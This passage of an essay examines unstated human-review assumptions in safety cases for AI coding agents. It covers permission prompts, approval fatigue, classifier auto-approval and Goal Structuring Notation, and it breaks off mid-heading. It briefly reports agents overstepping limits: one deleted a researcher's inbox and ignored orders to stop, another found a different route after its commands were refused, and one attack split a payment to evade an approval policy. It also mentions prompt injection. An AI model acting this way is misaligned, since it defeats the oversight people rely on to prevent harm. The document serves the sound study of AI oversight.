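# Finding unstated human-review assumptions in safety arguments for AI agents

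## Safety arguments and the premises they leave unstated

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases are central to safety assurance in many industries, and AI companies have begun to write them for their own systems. Some of those systems are AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. An argument that an agent is safe may depend on a person watching what it does and stopping harmful actions. The written argument may never mention that person or give evidence that they are paying attention.

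An unstated premise is easy to miss because the reader has no sentence to disagree with. Safety engineers have techniques for making such premises explicit. Philosophers who study everyday argument have long disagreed about when a reader may fairly attribute an unstated premise to an argument.

### What a safety case contains

Safety cases and security cases are both kinds of assurance case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) describes an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment".

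Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into three elements. The claim states the property the system should have. The evidence consists of facts about the system's design, construction and tested behavior. The argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. In all but the smallest cases, the argument has several steps. The top claim rests on some evidence and a subclaim, the subclaim rests on further evidence, and each step needs its own reason. Such a step is called an inference, which the international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines as a reasoning step that derives a claim from a list of premises "under a specified context".

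A claim holds only within its context, which includes the operating environment. One of the Working Group's examples is the claim that a press is acceptably safe to operate within a particular plant. If the owner moves the press to a plant with different operators and a different layout, the claim needs a new argument.

Most steps in a real safety case are what Rushby calls inductive, meaning that the premises give strong reason to accept the claim but do not guarantee it. Ideally, engineers would consider every circumstance a system will meet and everything that could go wrong, but these possibilities may be infinite and engineers' resources are finite. A reader therefore cannot find a missing premise just by checking whether the argument is logically valid, because an inductive argument fails that check even when nothing important is missing.

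### The person between an agent and its effects

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that take in information about their surroundings and act on them with some autonomy, using tools to reach particular goals. With a coding agent, for example, a developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the company's files and runs commands in a shell, the text interface programmers use to control a computer. Some of these commands only list files, but others delete a directory or overwrite a database.

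Two common arrangements let a person review an agent's actions before they take effect. One is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. In a typical example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop future prompts for commands of that form, switch to a mode in which software does the reviewing, or refuse.

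Only some actions require human approval. In Claude Code, "allow" rules let matching commands run without approval, "ask" rules force a prompt, and "deny" rules block the command. The program applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It also runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines an approval policy with a sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual preset lets the agent edit files and run commands inside the working directory without asking, but the agent must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network.

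The other arrangement is code review, in which someone reads the lines the agent added and removed before the change enters the shared code. OpenAI advises developers to treat Codex's suggestions like any other proposed change, which means running targeted checks and reading the differences. Code review happens later than a permission prompt. It can keep a bad edit out of the finished product, but it can't prevent harm from a shell command that has already run, such as one that deleted a database.

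Both products also offer automatic approval, which lets the agent act without waiting for a person's answer. Some versions remove the prompts, and others send the agent's requests to a second AI system, which allows or blocks them. A permission system therefore does not guarantee that a person is reviewing the agent's actions.

### An invented trial

Consider an invented company that wants to adopt a coding agent. The agent edits the company's repositories (its stores of program code) and runs shell commands. Commands on an allow-list run at once, and any other command triggers a permission prompt. Ten developers try the agent for eight weeks, or 40 working days. Each sees 40 prompts a day, 16,000 in all. At the end the company writes a short argument:

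> Ten developers used the agent for eight weeks and saw 16,000 permission prompts. No destructive command ran. The agent is safe, and we will give it to 50 developers.

This short argument has all the parts of a safety case. The claim is that the agent is safe, the evidence is the trial, and the inference is from eight harmless weeks to future use by five times as many people. There is almost no description of the environment, and no mention of anyone reading the prompts.

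### A test for what is missing

An unstated premise is a claim that the conclusion depends on but the written argument does not state. In the negation test for this dependence, a reader supposes that a candidate premise is false and asks whether the written argument, left unchanged, still supports the conclusion. If it does not, the conclusion depends on that premise.

Plumer, in *Necessary Assumptions* (1999), defines the idea precisely, with the American law school admission test in mind, which asks candidates to identify an argument's hidden assumption. A proposition qualifies only if it cannot be false while the rest of the argument is fully cogent. "Cogent" refers to the quality of the reasoning, so an inductive argument can be cogent without being a proof. The proposition also must not be a mere consequence or presupposition of a single statement in the argument, as "the company has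 50 developers" is, or something that all reasoning presupposes.

One of Plumer's examples is similar in structure to the company's argument. When only one of two identical twins has schizophrenia, certain areas of that twin's brain are smaller than the other's. When neither twin has it, researchers find no such difference. The argument's conclusion is that damage to the brain's structure causes schizophrenia, and its unstated assumption is that neither the illness itself nor the medication shrank those areas. If either did, that would explain the finding even if brain damage does not cause schizophrenia. Unstated premises often rule out another explanation of the evidence, as this one does.

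The company's evidence also has a rival explanation. Its argument includes the commands that ran but omits those the developers refused. The agent may never have proposed a destructive command, in which case the developers' answers made no difference, or it may have proposed several that the developers refused.

The human-review premise is that a person examines the agent's actions and stops the harmful ones in time. The test is to suppose that this is false of the 50 developers because they approve whatever appears. The trial record still counts in the agent's favor if the agent proposed nothing destructive, but if the ten developers were refusing destructive commands, the record reflects a safeguard that the 50 will not have. The company has given no reason to favor either explanation, so the conclusion loses the support it seemed to have, which makes the premise load-bearing.

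The result holds for the argument as written, but more evidence could change it. If the company examined its refused prompts and found no destructive commands, it could add that finding to the argument, which would then depend much less on human review, at least for work like that in the trial. Plumer's criterion allows for this because it measures a candidate premise against the premises the argument already has.

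The test also shows that the conclusion "the agent is safe" is ambiguous. It might describe the agent alone or the agent together with the developers who answer its prompts. If it describes the agent alone, the argument needs the premise that the developers' refusals did not produce the clean record. If it describes the agent and developers together, the refusals may have produced the record, but the 50 developers must then refuse as reliably as the ten did. The second reading is fairer because the company intends to keep the prompts on.

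Stephen Norris and Robert Ennis denied that any significant assumption is logically necessary. Ennis argued that a narrower assumption can always replace a broad one. For example, "Mike is a dog, so Mike is an animal" seems to need the premise that all dogs are animals, but the premise that all dogs with names beginning with M are animals would seem to be enough. In answer to both, Plumer argues that nothing in the argument makes Mike's name relevant, so whatever follows from Mike's being a dog follows for any dog.

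The company could narrow its premise in the same way, since its argument needs someone to read only the few prompts that matter. A careful statement of the premise should not demand more. But nothing marks the dangerous prompts in advance, so a developer can catch them reliably only by reading nearly all the others closely enough to tell the difference. The narrower premise therefore requires almost as much attention as the broad one.

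### Premises in the author's mind and premises in the argument

Burke (1985) reports in *Unstated Premises* that Ennis distinguished used assumptions from needed ones, a distinction that matters to anyone who reviews a safety case. A used assumption is an unstated reason that the author relied on, consciously or not. A needed assumption is a proposition that the argument requires in order to be good. Identifying a used assumption means proposing a hypothesis about the author, and the best hypothesis is the one that best explains what the author wrote.

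The assumption an author used can differ from the assumption the argument needs. Perhaps the employee who wrote the company's argument assumed that the vendor had trained the agent never to delete anything. An interviewer could get an honest account of that assumption and still miss the human-review premise, which the argument needs whether or not its author ever thought of it. The needed assumption matters more for safety, because a destructive command does the same damage whatever the author had in mind. Interviews are still worthwhile because they might lead to evidence that the argument lacks, such as the vendor's training records.

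Burke adds a third category, the propositions that must be true for the inference to be justified. He notes that there are infinitely many of these, such as the proposition that at least one thing is either an inference or a polar bear, and he thinks few of them deserve to be called premises. He advises critics to add a missing premise only if they accept it themselves. If they reject every candidate, he says, they should criticize the inference directly and leave the argument as it is.

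That is reasonable advice for evaluating an essay once, but ISO/IEC/IEEE requires the owners of a safety case to maintain it as the system, its environment or its use changes, because such changes can affect the assumptions behind the argument. They can't revisit an assumption that isn't written down, so a reviewer who doubts that the developers read the prompts has good reason to record both the premise and the doubt for the next reviewer.

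The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work in the 1950s heavily influenced the early development of Goal Structuring Notation, used the term "warrant" for the general rule that justifies the step from facts to claim. An arguer would give the warrant in reply to someone who accepted the facts but asked what they had to do with the claim. The company's warrant might be that if a tool does no damage in eight weeks of ordinary work, it will do none in similar work afterwards. Plumer likewise treats a necessary assumption as an "inference license".

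The human-review premise is better described as a condition on that warrant. Eight harmless weeks are a guide to the future unless the developers stop reading. Toulmin made such exceptions a separate part of his scheme and called them conditions of rebuttal. In his terms, Ennis's used assumption may be the warrant that the author would offer if challenged. The needed assumptions include the conditions under which that warrant holds, which the author may not have considered.

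Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence on assurance cases. Logic lets a reader judge an argument's reasoning separately from its subject matter, and he thinks Toulmin's approach gives that up. He also finds little difference between an assumption and any other subclaim, since a claim depends on the truth of all of them. The human-review premise is an example that supports his view on this point. An author who treats it as an exception to a rule of thumb might mention it only if asked, but listing it as a premise makes it a statement about 50 developers that is either true or false.

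### Faults that resemble a missing premise

Other defects in a safety argument can look much the same on a quick reading, and they need different repairs.

If the company had written "developers read every prompt before they answer it" without offering any support, that would be a stated but unsupported assumption. Goal Structuring Notation has a symbol for such assumptions, and the Working Group defines the symbol's content as an "intentionally unsubstantiated" statement. Because the author relies on the assumption openly, a reader who knows the developers can object at once, so the argument is still useful even if the assumption proves false.

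Evidence is missing when an author intends to support a claim but has not yet done so. For example, the company might claim that its developers refuse destructive commands and promise a study that it has not run. The notation has a mark for undeveloped claims, so readers can see that support is missing, and the author can fix the problem by supplying it.

A vague term leaves the reader unsure what the claim is. The company does not explain, for example, whether "destructive" covers a command that overwrites a colleague's unfinished work. A definition would fix this. A term that changes meaning within an argument is more troublesome because the change can hide a premise. The Working Group warns that "software" may refer to different things at successive levels of one argument. Similarly, the company's "agent" means an agent whose commands ten people could refuse when it appears in the evidence,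 but could mean the agent alone in the conclusion.

The Working Group's guidance comes closest to discussing the unstated premise when it warns against "leaps of faith", steps too large for a reader to follow. In its example, an author supports the claim that a press is safe only by saying that a cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. The fix is to add the missing steps: the argument addresses each identified hazard, one hazard is that the machinery traps an operator's hands, and the cage deals with that hazard. Adding the missing steps would also improve the company's argument, which goes from "no destructive command ran" to "the agent is safe". But a reader is less likely to notice the gap there than in the press example, because the company's conclusion seems to follow naturally from the evidence.

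### Why authors do not say them

Authors often don't notice that their argument is missing a premise. According to teaching notes from the University of Idaho, people make logical leaps either because they do not notice them or because they do not think of them as leaps. Expertise makes this worse. Authors usually know a system better than their reviewers do, as the Working Group points out, and skip steps in the reasoning that seem obvious to them. At a company where everyone answers permission prompts all day, authors can easily overlook their assumption that a person will review what the agent does.

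A larger cause is that a test result holds under the conditions of the test, but people tend to omit those conditions when they copy the result into an argument. ISO/IEC/IEEE guards against this by giving every item of evidence four fields: the artifact itself, the scope within which it applies, its uncertainty, and its assumptions. For the company's trial, the artifact is the record of eight weeks. The scope would be ten particular developers, their repositories, one version of the agent and one allow-list. The uncertainty would include whether the record captured every command. One assumption would be that the developers answered the prompts as they and their colleagues will answer them later. The company's argument is accurate, but it includes only a headline result from the artifact and omits the other three fields, including the human-review premise.

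Conditions can also change after the argument is finished. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a product that by default asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files. That default changed on August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans now use a classifier, an automated check that reviews actions in place of the user, unless the user or an administrator has fixed a different setting. If the invented company had used Claude Code on a Team plan, run its trial in June and July, and never fixed a setting, the classifier would have replaced its developers as the reviewer by September. The classifier might well be the better reviewer, but the trial would be evidence about an arrangement the company no longer used, even though nothing in its written argument had become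 false.

Smaller changes also alter the amount of human review. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to see that prompt again, the program can save a rule that covers future sessions anywhere in the repository. Commands that match the rule then run without asking the developer. Results from the first and last weeks of a trial may therefore reflect different amounts of human review, even though the product name and settings page are the same.

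### Can an argument state everything it needs?

Suppose the company accepts the criticism and sets out to write down every premise. An old puzzle suggests that it will never finish. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue of 1895, has the Tortoise consider a short argument from geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
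- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles adds the link as a premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still refuses Z, because nobody has stated that these three premises are enough. Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The same objection applies to D and to every premise after it, so no argument could ever be complete if it had to state everything it relies on.

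The usual answer is that Achilles should never have agreed to write down C. That sentence states the step from premises to conclusion, and people take the step by reasoning in accordance with C, without adding it as a premise. For this reason, Plumer does not count general rules of inference as necessary assumptions. Excluding them stops Carroll's regress, but it does not deal with Burke's endless list of background truths or the endless supply of rival explanations. Plumer observes that the argument about the twins does not have to rule out visitors from space who shrink the brains of schizophrenics with a ray gun.

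A practical reply to all of these is that an author needs to state only the premises that the argument depends on and that could credibly fail. Four candidate premises from the company's argument illustrate this.

| Candidate premise | Load-bearing? | Could it credibly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one thing is either an inference or a polar bear | Yes | No |
| If the premises are true, and their truth guarantees the conclusion, then the conclusion is true | Yes | No |
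| The 50 developers will examine the agent's commands and refuse the destructive ones in time | Yes | Yes |
| If no destructive command ran in the trial, the agent is safe for 50 developers | Yes | Yes |

The question of credible failure excludes the polar bear candidate and the one in the second row, which is Carroll's kind of premise. The load-bearing requirement excluded neither. The human-review premise stays, as it should. The last candidate also stays, but it is useless because it only repeats the company's inference in the form of a premise. Burke calls such an addition the reiterative candidate and explains that checking it is never easier than checking the original inference.

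The reply therefore needs to add that a premise is worth stating if someone can investigate it more easily than the whole inference. The human-review premise meets this condition because the company can count refusals, or show developers a harmless imitation of a destructive command and see how many approve it. With this condition, the reply works against both Carroll and Burke's trivial truths.

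It is weaker against rival explanations, because "credibly" calls for judgment. Plumer can dismiss the ray gun as irrelevant to a scientific argument, but a safety argument has to consider unlikely events, and what looks far-fetched depends on what the reader knows. Someone new to coding agents might find it absurd that text on a web page could take control of one. OpenAI warns in its guidance that an agent can follow untrusted instructions planted in such text. The ten developers may have met no hostile page in eight weeks, and someone writing the argument who had never heard of the attack would not think to mention it.

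Usage data suggest that human review can fail in practice. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and infers that many approve by reflex. It also found that a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips the prompts. A high approval rate does not by itself prove inattention, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Still, these figures make failure plausible enough that an author who relies on human review should state that premise.

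The reply has another limit, which better judgment would not remove. The negation test can only be applied to a premise that someone has already thought of, and it does not help find one. Whoever wrote the company's argument could apply the test correctly to every premise that came to mind and still miss the one about the developers.

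## What it means to say that a person checks the agent

The human-review premise, that a person stops the agent's harmful actions in time, contains at least eight claims, each of which can fail while the others hold. At the invented company, for instance, developers could read every prompt carefully and still miss a destructive command that the allow-list let through. Listing the claims separately provides more premises for the negation test.

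| Claim | How it could fail at the invented company |
|---|---|
| Every relevant action reaches a person | A destructive command matches the allow-list and runs at once |
| It does so before the effect, or while someone can still undo the effect | A developer discovers a deletion in the next day's code review |
| The person reads the request | A developer presses "approve" while reading email |
| The request shows enough, and what it shows is what will run | The prompt names a script but does not show its contents |
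| The person can recognize harm | A developer does not know that the database is the live one |
| The person can refuse, and the refusal holds | The agent gets the same result with a different command |
| The judgment does not rest on the agent's own account | A developer reads the agent's description and skips the command |
| All this still holds as volume grows | The fortieth prompt of the day gets less attention than the first |

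An action is "relevant" if it could cause the harm that the safety argument rules out. A person stops a harmful command only if the first seven claims all hold for that command. If each held for 95% of harmful commands, independently of the others, all seven would hold for about 70% of them.

### Whether an action reaches a person in time

Users' settings determine which actions need their approval, and many users choose to see few prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. By its count, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which run whatever code they receive. A rule that allows Python is almost as broad as one that allows everything, because the agent can write a harmful program and run it without approval.

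*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically.

Even a policy that requires human approval may apply that requirement to the wrong unit, such as each payment instead of the total. In one attack in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent split a payment into pieces small enough for the policy to allow without a person's approval. The attack succeeded every time when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one.

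Whether a request comes in time depends partly on whether someone can undo the agent's action. Checking the result after the agent has finished is enough for a bad edit in a repository with a full history, but too late for a leaked password. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished.

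Even a prompt that appears before the action can be out of date. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that windows and files can change between the check and the action. A developer might approve a command that empties a folder just before a colleague saves work there.

### Whether the person reads the request

Most of the evidence on whether people read permission requests is self-reported. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a smaller study of 16 agent users, only three read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

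Even if a company shows that its developers carefully review all the agent's code, that is poor evidence that they also review its actions carefully before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

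Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not apply to a particular team.

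Average reviewing habits can also mislead, because a safety argument depends on how people treat the few harmful requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A developer who approves a hundred file listings without checking them might still stop at a deletion. Only an experiment that shows people a harmful request can establish whether they stop it.

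### What the request shows

A person can read an approval prompt in full and still not learn enough to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 incident reports to uninformative prompts and gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, and the prompt does not show the script.

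*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes four things that a prompt could add: the action's exact arguments, the policy that applies, the agent's earlier actions, and their combined consequence. The conventional interface in its user study shows none of these. Earlier actions matter in the split payment example because each small payment looks harmless on its own.

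Some of what a prompt shows may come from the agent. A hurried developer will probably read the short description in a Claude Code prompt and not the exact command. When Anthropic built the classifier that can answer prompts in place of the user, it withheld the agent's messages and descriptions of its actions, which human reviewers routinely see, so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the output of its tools made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, which are well-intended but go beyond what the user authorized.

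A reviewer who sees only the command, without the agent's account, may not know where the agent got the name of the job it wants to cancel. A record written by the surrounding program avoids part of this problem because it shows which commands ran, without relying on the agent's displayed reasoning, which is only the agent's version of why it ran them.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Anthropic ran the largest direct test of whether people stop dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The figure combines several of the claims in the table, because a tester who approved the command may not have read it, may not have understood it, or may have seen the danger and not cared. The testers worked in an artificial environment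 with nothing of their own at risk, and the owner of a real database might be more careful. But the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, and many real dangers are harder to spot.

People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to answer a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The session was short and the prompts described each action in plain language, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. The rate also varied by action. In this group, 88.2% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 20.6% approved a public post saying that the user was traveling.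 Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since Yan counted any action the task did not call for as overreach, whether or not it did harm.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of code review, comes closer to measuring recognition on its own. In the study, 36 people each did six Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent produced code with a defect that the supplied tests did not catch, and the researchers had warned participants that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six and seven people in those groups. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught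 the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the review worked, and a company can't expect someone who spends ten seconds at a prompt to catch defects as well as someone who spends ten minutes.

Recognizing harm prevents it only if the person then refuses the request. Developers are usually technically able to refuse, but a deadline may pressure them to approve. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about approving requests without much thought while rushing to deliver something. Another had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and took another route. The interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Refusing a command blocks one way of reaching a result, but an agent that keeps pursuing the result may find another.

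### What happens as requests multiply

Anthropic's testers grew less careful within a single session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A visible mistake by the agent may restore attention only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught a hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when it came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but once out of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

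Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent not only tires people but also erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an industrial machine does, the less practice its operator gets. The operator is therefore least prepared in the rare cases where intervention matters most. An agent's user also has to get the task done while overseeing the agent, and learns from constant prompts to approve by habit. Over a longer period, a user who has handed over the work loses the skill and the awareness of the current situation needed to judge when to refuse.

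Developers may use approvals as a signal of success when they train or evaluate agents, which could create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, that signal rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user even less careful.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as a long plan unfolds. They also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because explanations may be wrong and reading them takes the same scarce attention. Their proposals include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and having people record their own view before they see the agent's.

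Anthropic's experiment is direct evidence of declining attention, but the claim about lost skill relies mostly on research into other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between people's experience with agents and their success in resolving hidden defects, so their study doesn't support the idea that practice with agents makes people either worse or better reviewers. With 36 participants, though, it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

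### Approval, monitoring and other kinds of checking

"Human oversight" in a safety argument can refer to several arrangements. Approval makes the agent wait until a person permits the action. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint more broadly, as a point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. Notification tells a person about an action without delaying it. In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. Sampling means examining a fraction of the actions, and after-the-fact review means examining work the agent has finished.

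For an irreversible action, approval is the only one of these checks that guarantees a person the chance to act in time. Live monitoring works only if the person is faster than the agent and the agent obeys an order to stop. Yan describes an agent that a safety researcher had told to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

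Monitoring can also narrow what a person notices. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as a shop that slips an extra item into the cart. Supervised agents avoided more of these designs, but the supervisors focused on the agent's path and became less aware of the manipulation around it.

Sampling and after-the-fact review are better suited to measuring an agent's behavior than to stopping it. Someone at the company who examined one prompt in 20 afterward would expect to see only one in 20 of the harmful ones, but could estimate over time how common those were. They would need records, and only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit agent actions.

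Real arrangements do not always fit these definitions neatly. Suppose a developer approves an agent's plan to "tidy the test database" but never sees the individual commands. The plan is the agent's own account of what it intends to do, so the approval covers the commands only if something else keeps them within the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its later actions, without assurance that those actions would stay within it.

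A batch approval covers many actions with one answer. If the batch is a complete list of edits that have not yet taken effect, a person can consider them together and may spot a problem that separate prompts would hide. The check is weaker if the list is too long to read or if the developer can't refuse one item without refusing them all. Choosing "don't ask again" changes the policy, because it approves commands the agent has not yet written.

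When another AI answers the prompt, the human-review premise is false for that action, even if the answer is good. The safety argument then needs a premise about the AI's accuracy. In an early evaluation on 52 real overeager actions, Anthropic's classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

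An agent may answer a prompt that was meant for its user. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted permission pop-ups into five Android apps that agents were operating. The agents' answers varied with the task and with the app that appeared to be the source of the request, and the agents did not consistently grant as little access as possible. A log that recorded these answers as "approved" would look like evidence of human review unless it also recorded who gave the approval.

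An agent might send a file to a customer and then ask whether it was the right file. Because no answer can bring the file back, the question is a notification, even though it looks like a permission prompt. It may still prevent a second mistake. The same question about an edit in a repository with a full history could be a real check, since the developer can undo the edit.

### The case for asking less often

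The strongest case for selective review is that people have limited attention and most prompts are for harmless commands. Software can handle the routine requests and leave people the few that deserve thought. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this argument. Users refuse only 3% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but they show that the same users do push back when they have something substantial to judge.

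Anthropic also ran its classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 (89.6%), so adding the testers to the classifier would have improved the result by less than one percentage point. The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands the classifier missed (about 5%) than those it caught (about 15%).

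Results from real use also favor the classifier over manual approval, though the evidence is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

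Many users would welcome fewer interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 11 preferred to check in at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 15 of 16 people preferred a system that reuses an approval only within set limits over the ordinary prompts.

The evidence that people review more carefully when they see fewer prompts is weak. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the required actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% among people who answered all 18 prompts. Others, who set standing rules in advance and saw 10.9 prompts on average, blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds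 of the overreach they were asked about. An 18-action day may be too short for fatigue to set in, so the experiment does not rule out that fewer prompts would help over a working week.

Anthropic's classifier has an advantage because it is accurate enough to block most dangerous actions without human review. The case for selective review is therefore strongest where a good classifier does the routine checking, and it depends on selecting the right actions for people to review. *Approve What, Exactly?* reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation of fatigue, in which fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain. Anthropic advises against using the classifier as a direct replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

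### What a clean log can show

A simple calculation shows how little the trial's clean log reveals about the agent. All the rates in it are illustrative. Let p be the number of harmful commands that the agent proposes in prompts each day, r the chance that a developer reads such a prompt, and s the chance that a developer who reads it recognizes the harm. Developers stop a fraction rs of the harmful proposals, so the number that run each day is

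p(1 − rs).

The formula assumes that every harmful command produces a prompt in time and that every refusal holds, so it is generous to human review.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Then the trial's 16,000 prompts contained 16 harmful proposals. In deployment, 50 developers who each see 40 prompts a day will answer 2,000 a day, including two harmful ones.

| Situation | Harmful proposals | r | s | Harmful commands expected to run |
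|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, full attention | 16 in eight weeks | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 in eight weeks |
| Deployment, same attention | 2 a day | 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 a day |
| Deployment, one harmful prompt in five read | 2 a day | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.62 a day |
| Deployment, automatic approval | 2 a day | 0 | not applicable | 2 a day |

A clean log is unsurprising when the developers are expected to miss only 0.8 harmful commands in the whole trial. If they caught each of the 16 independently with probability 0.95, they had a 0.95^16, or about 44%, chance of catching them all. An agent that never proposes anything harmful would always produce a clean log. A clean log is therefore only 2.3 times as likely with the harmless agent as with the dangerous agent and attentive reviewers, which is too small a difference to establish which agent produced it.

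The log is still evidence against the combination of many harmful proposals and little reading. If the agent had made 16 harmful proposals and developers had read only one in five, about 13 harmful commands would have run, and a clean log would have been almost impossible. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that p(1 − rs) was small, either because p was small or because rs was close to 1. Which explanation is correct matters as soon as developers' attention changes. Under automatic approval, a harmless agent would stay harmless, but the dangerous one would go from 0.1 harmful commands a day to two.

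Anthropic's experiment suggests how low attention might fall. Its 13.6% refusal rate corresponds to rs, and at that rate an average of 1.73 of the two daily proposals would run. Even if attention never slipped, the larger number of users would matter, because 0.1 harmful commands a day adds up to four in the next eight weeks.

Reading the refused prompts could distinguish between the two explanations. If the agent was dangerous and the developers were attentive, they refused about 15 harmful commands during the trial, and if the agent was harmless, they refused none. Counting refusals would not be enough, because at the 3% refusal rate among Claude Code users, 16,000 prompts would produce about 480 refusals, most of them probably for ordinary reasons such as a clumsy approach to the task.

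## Assumption and context nodes in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, lets an author draw a safety argument as a diagram, with each claim, reasoning step and piece of evidence in its own labeled shape. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the current rules, published as the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The shapes for context and assumptions give an author an obvious place to write the human-review premise. But an author can also put that premise where few readers will question it, or leave it out and still follow the notation's rules.

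### Six elements and two links

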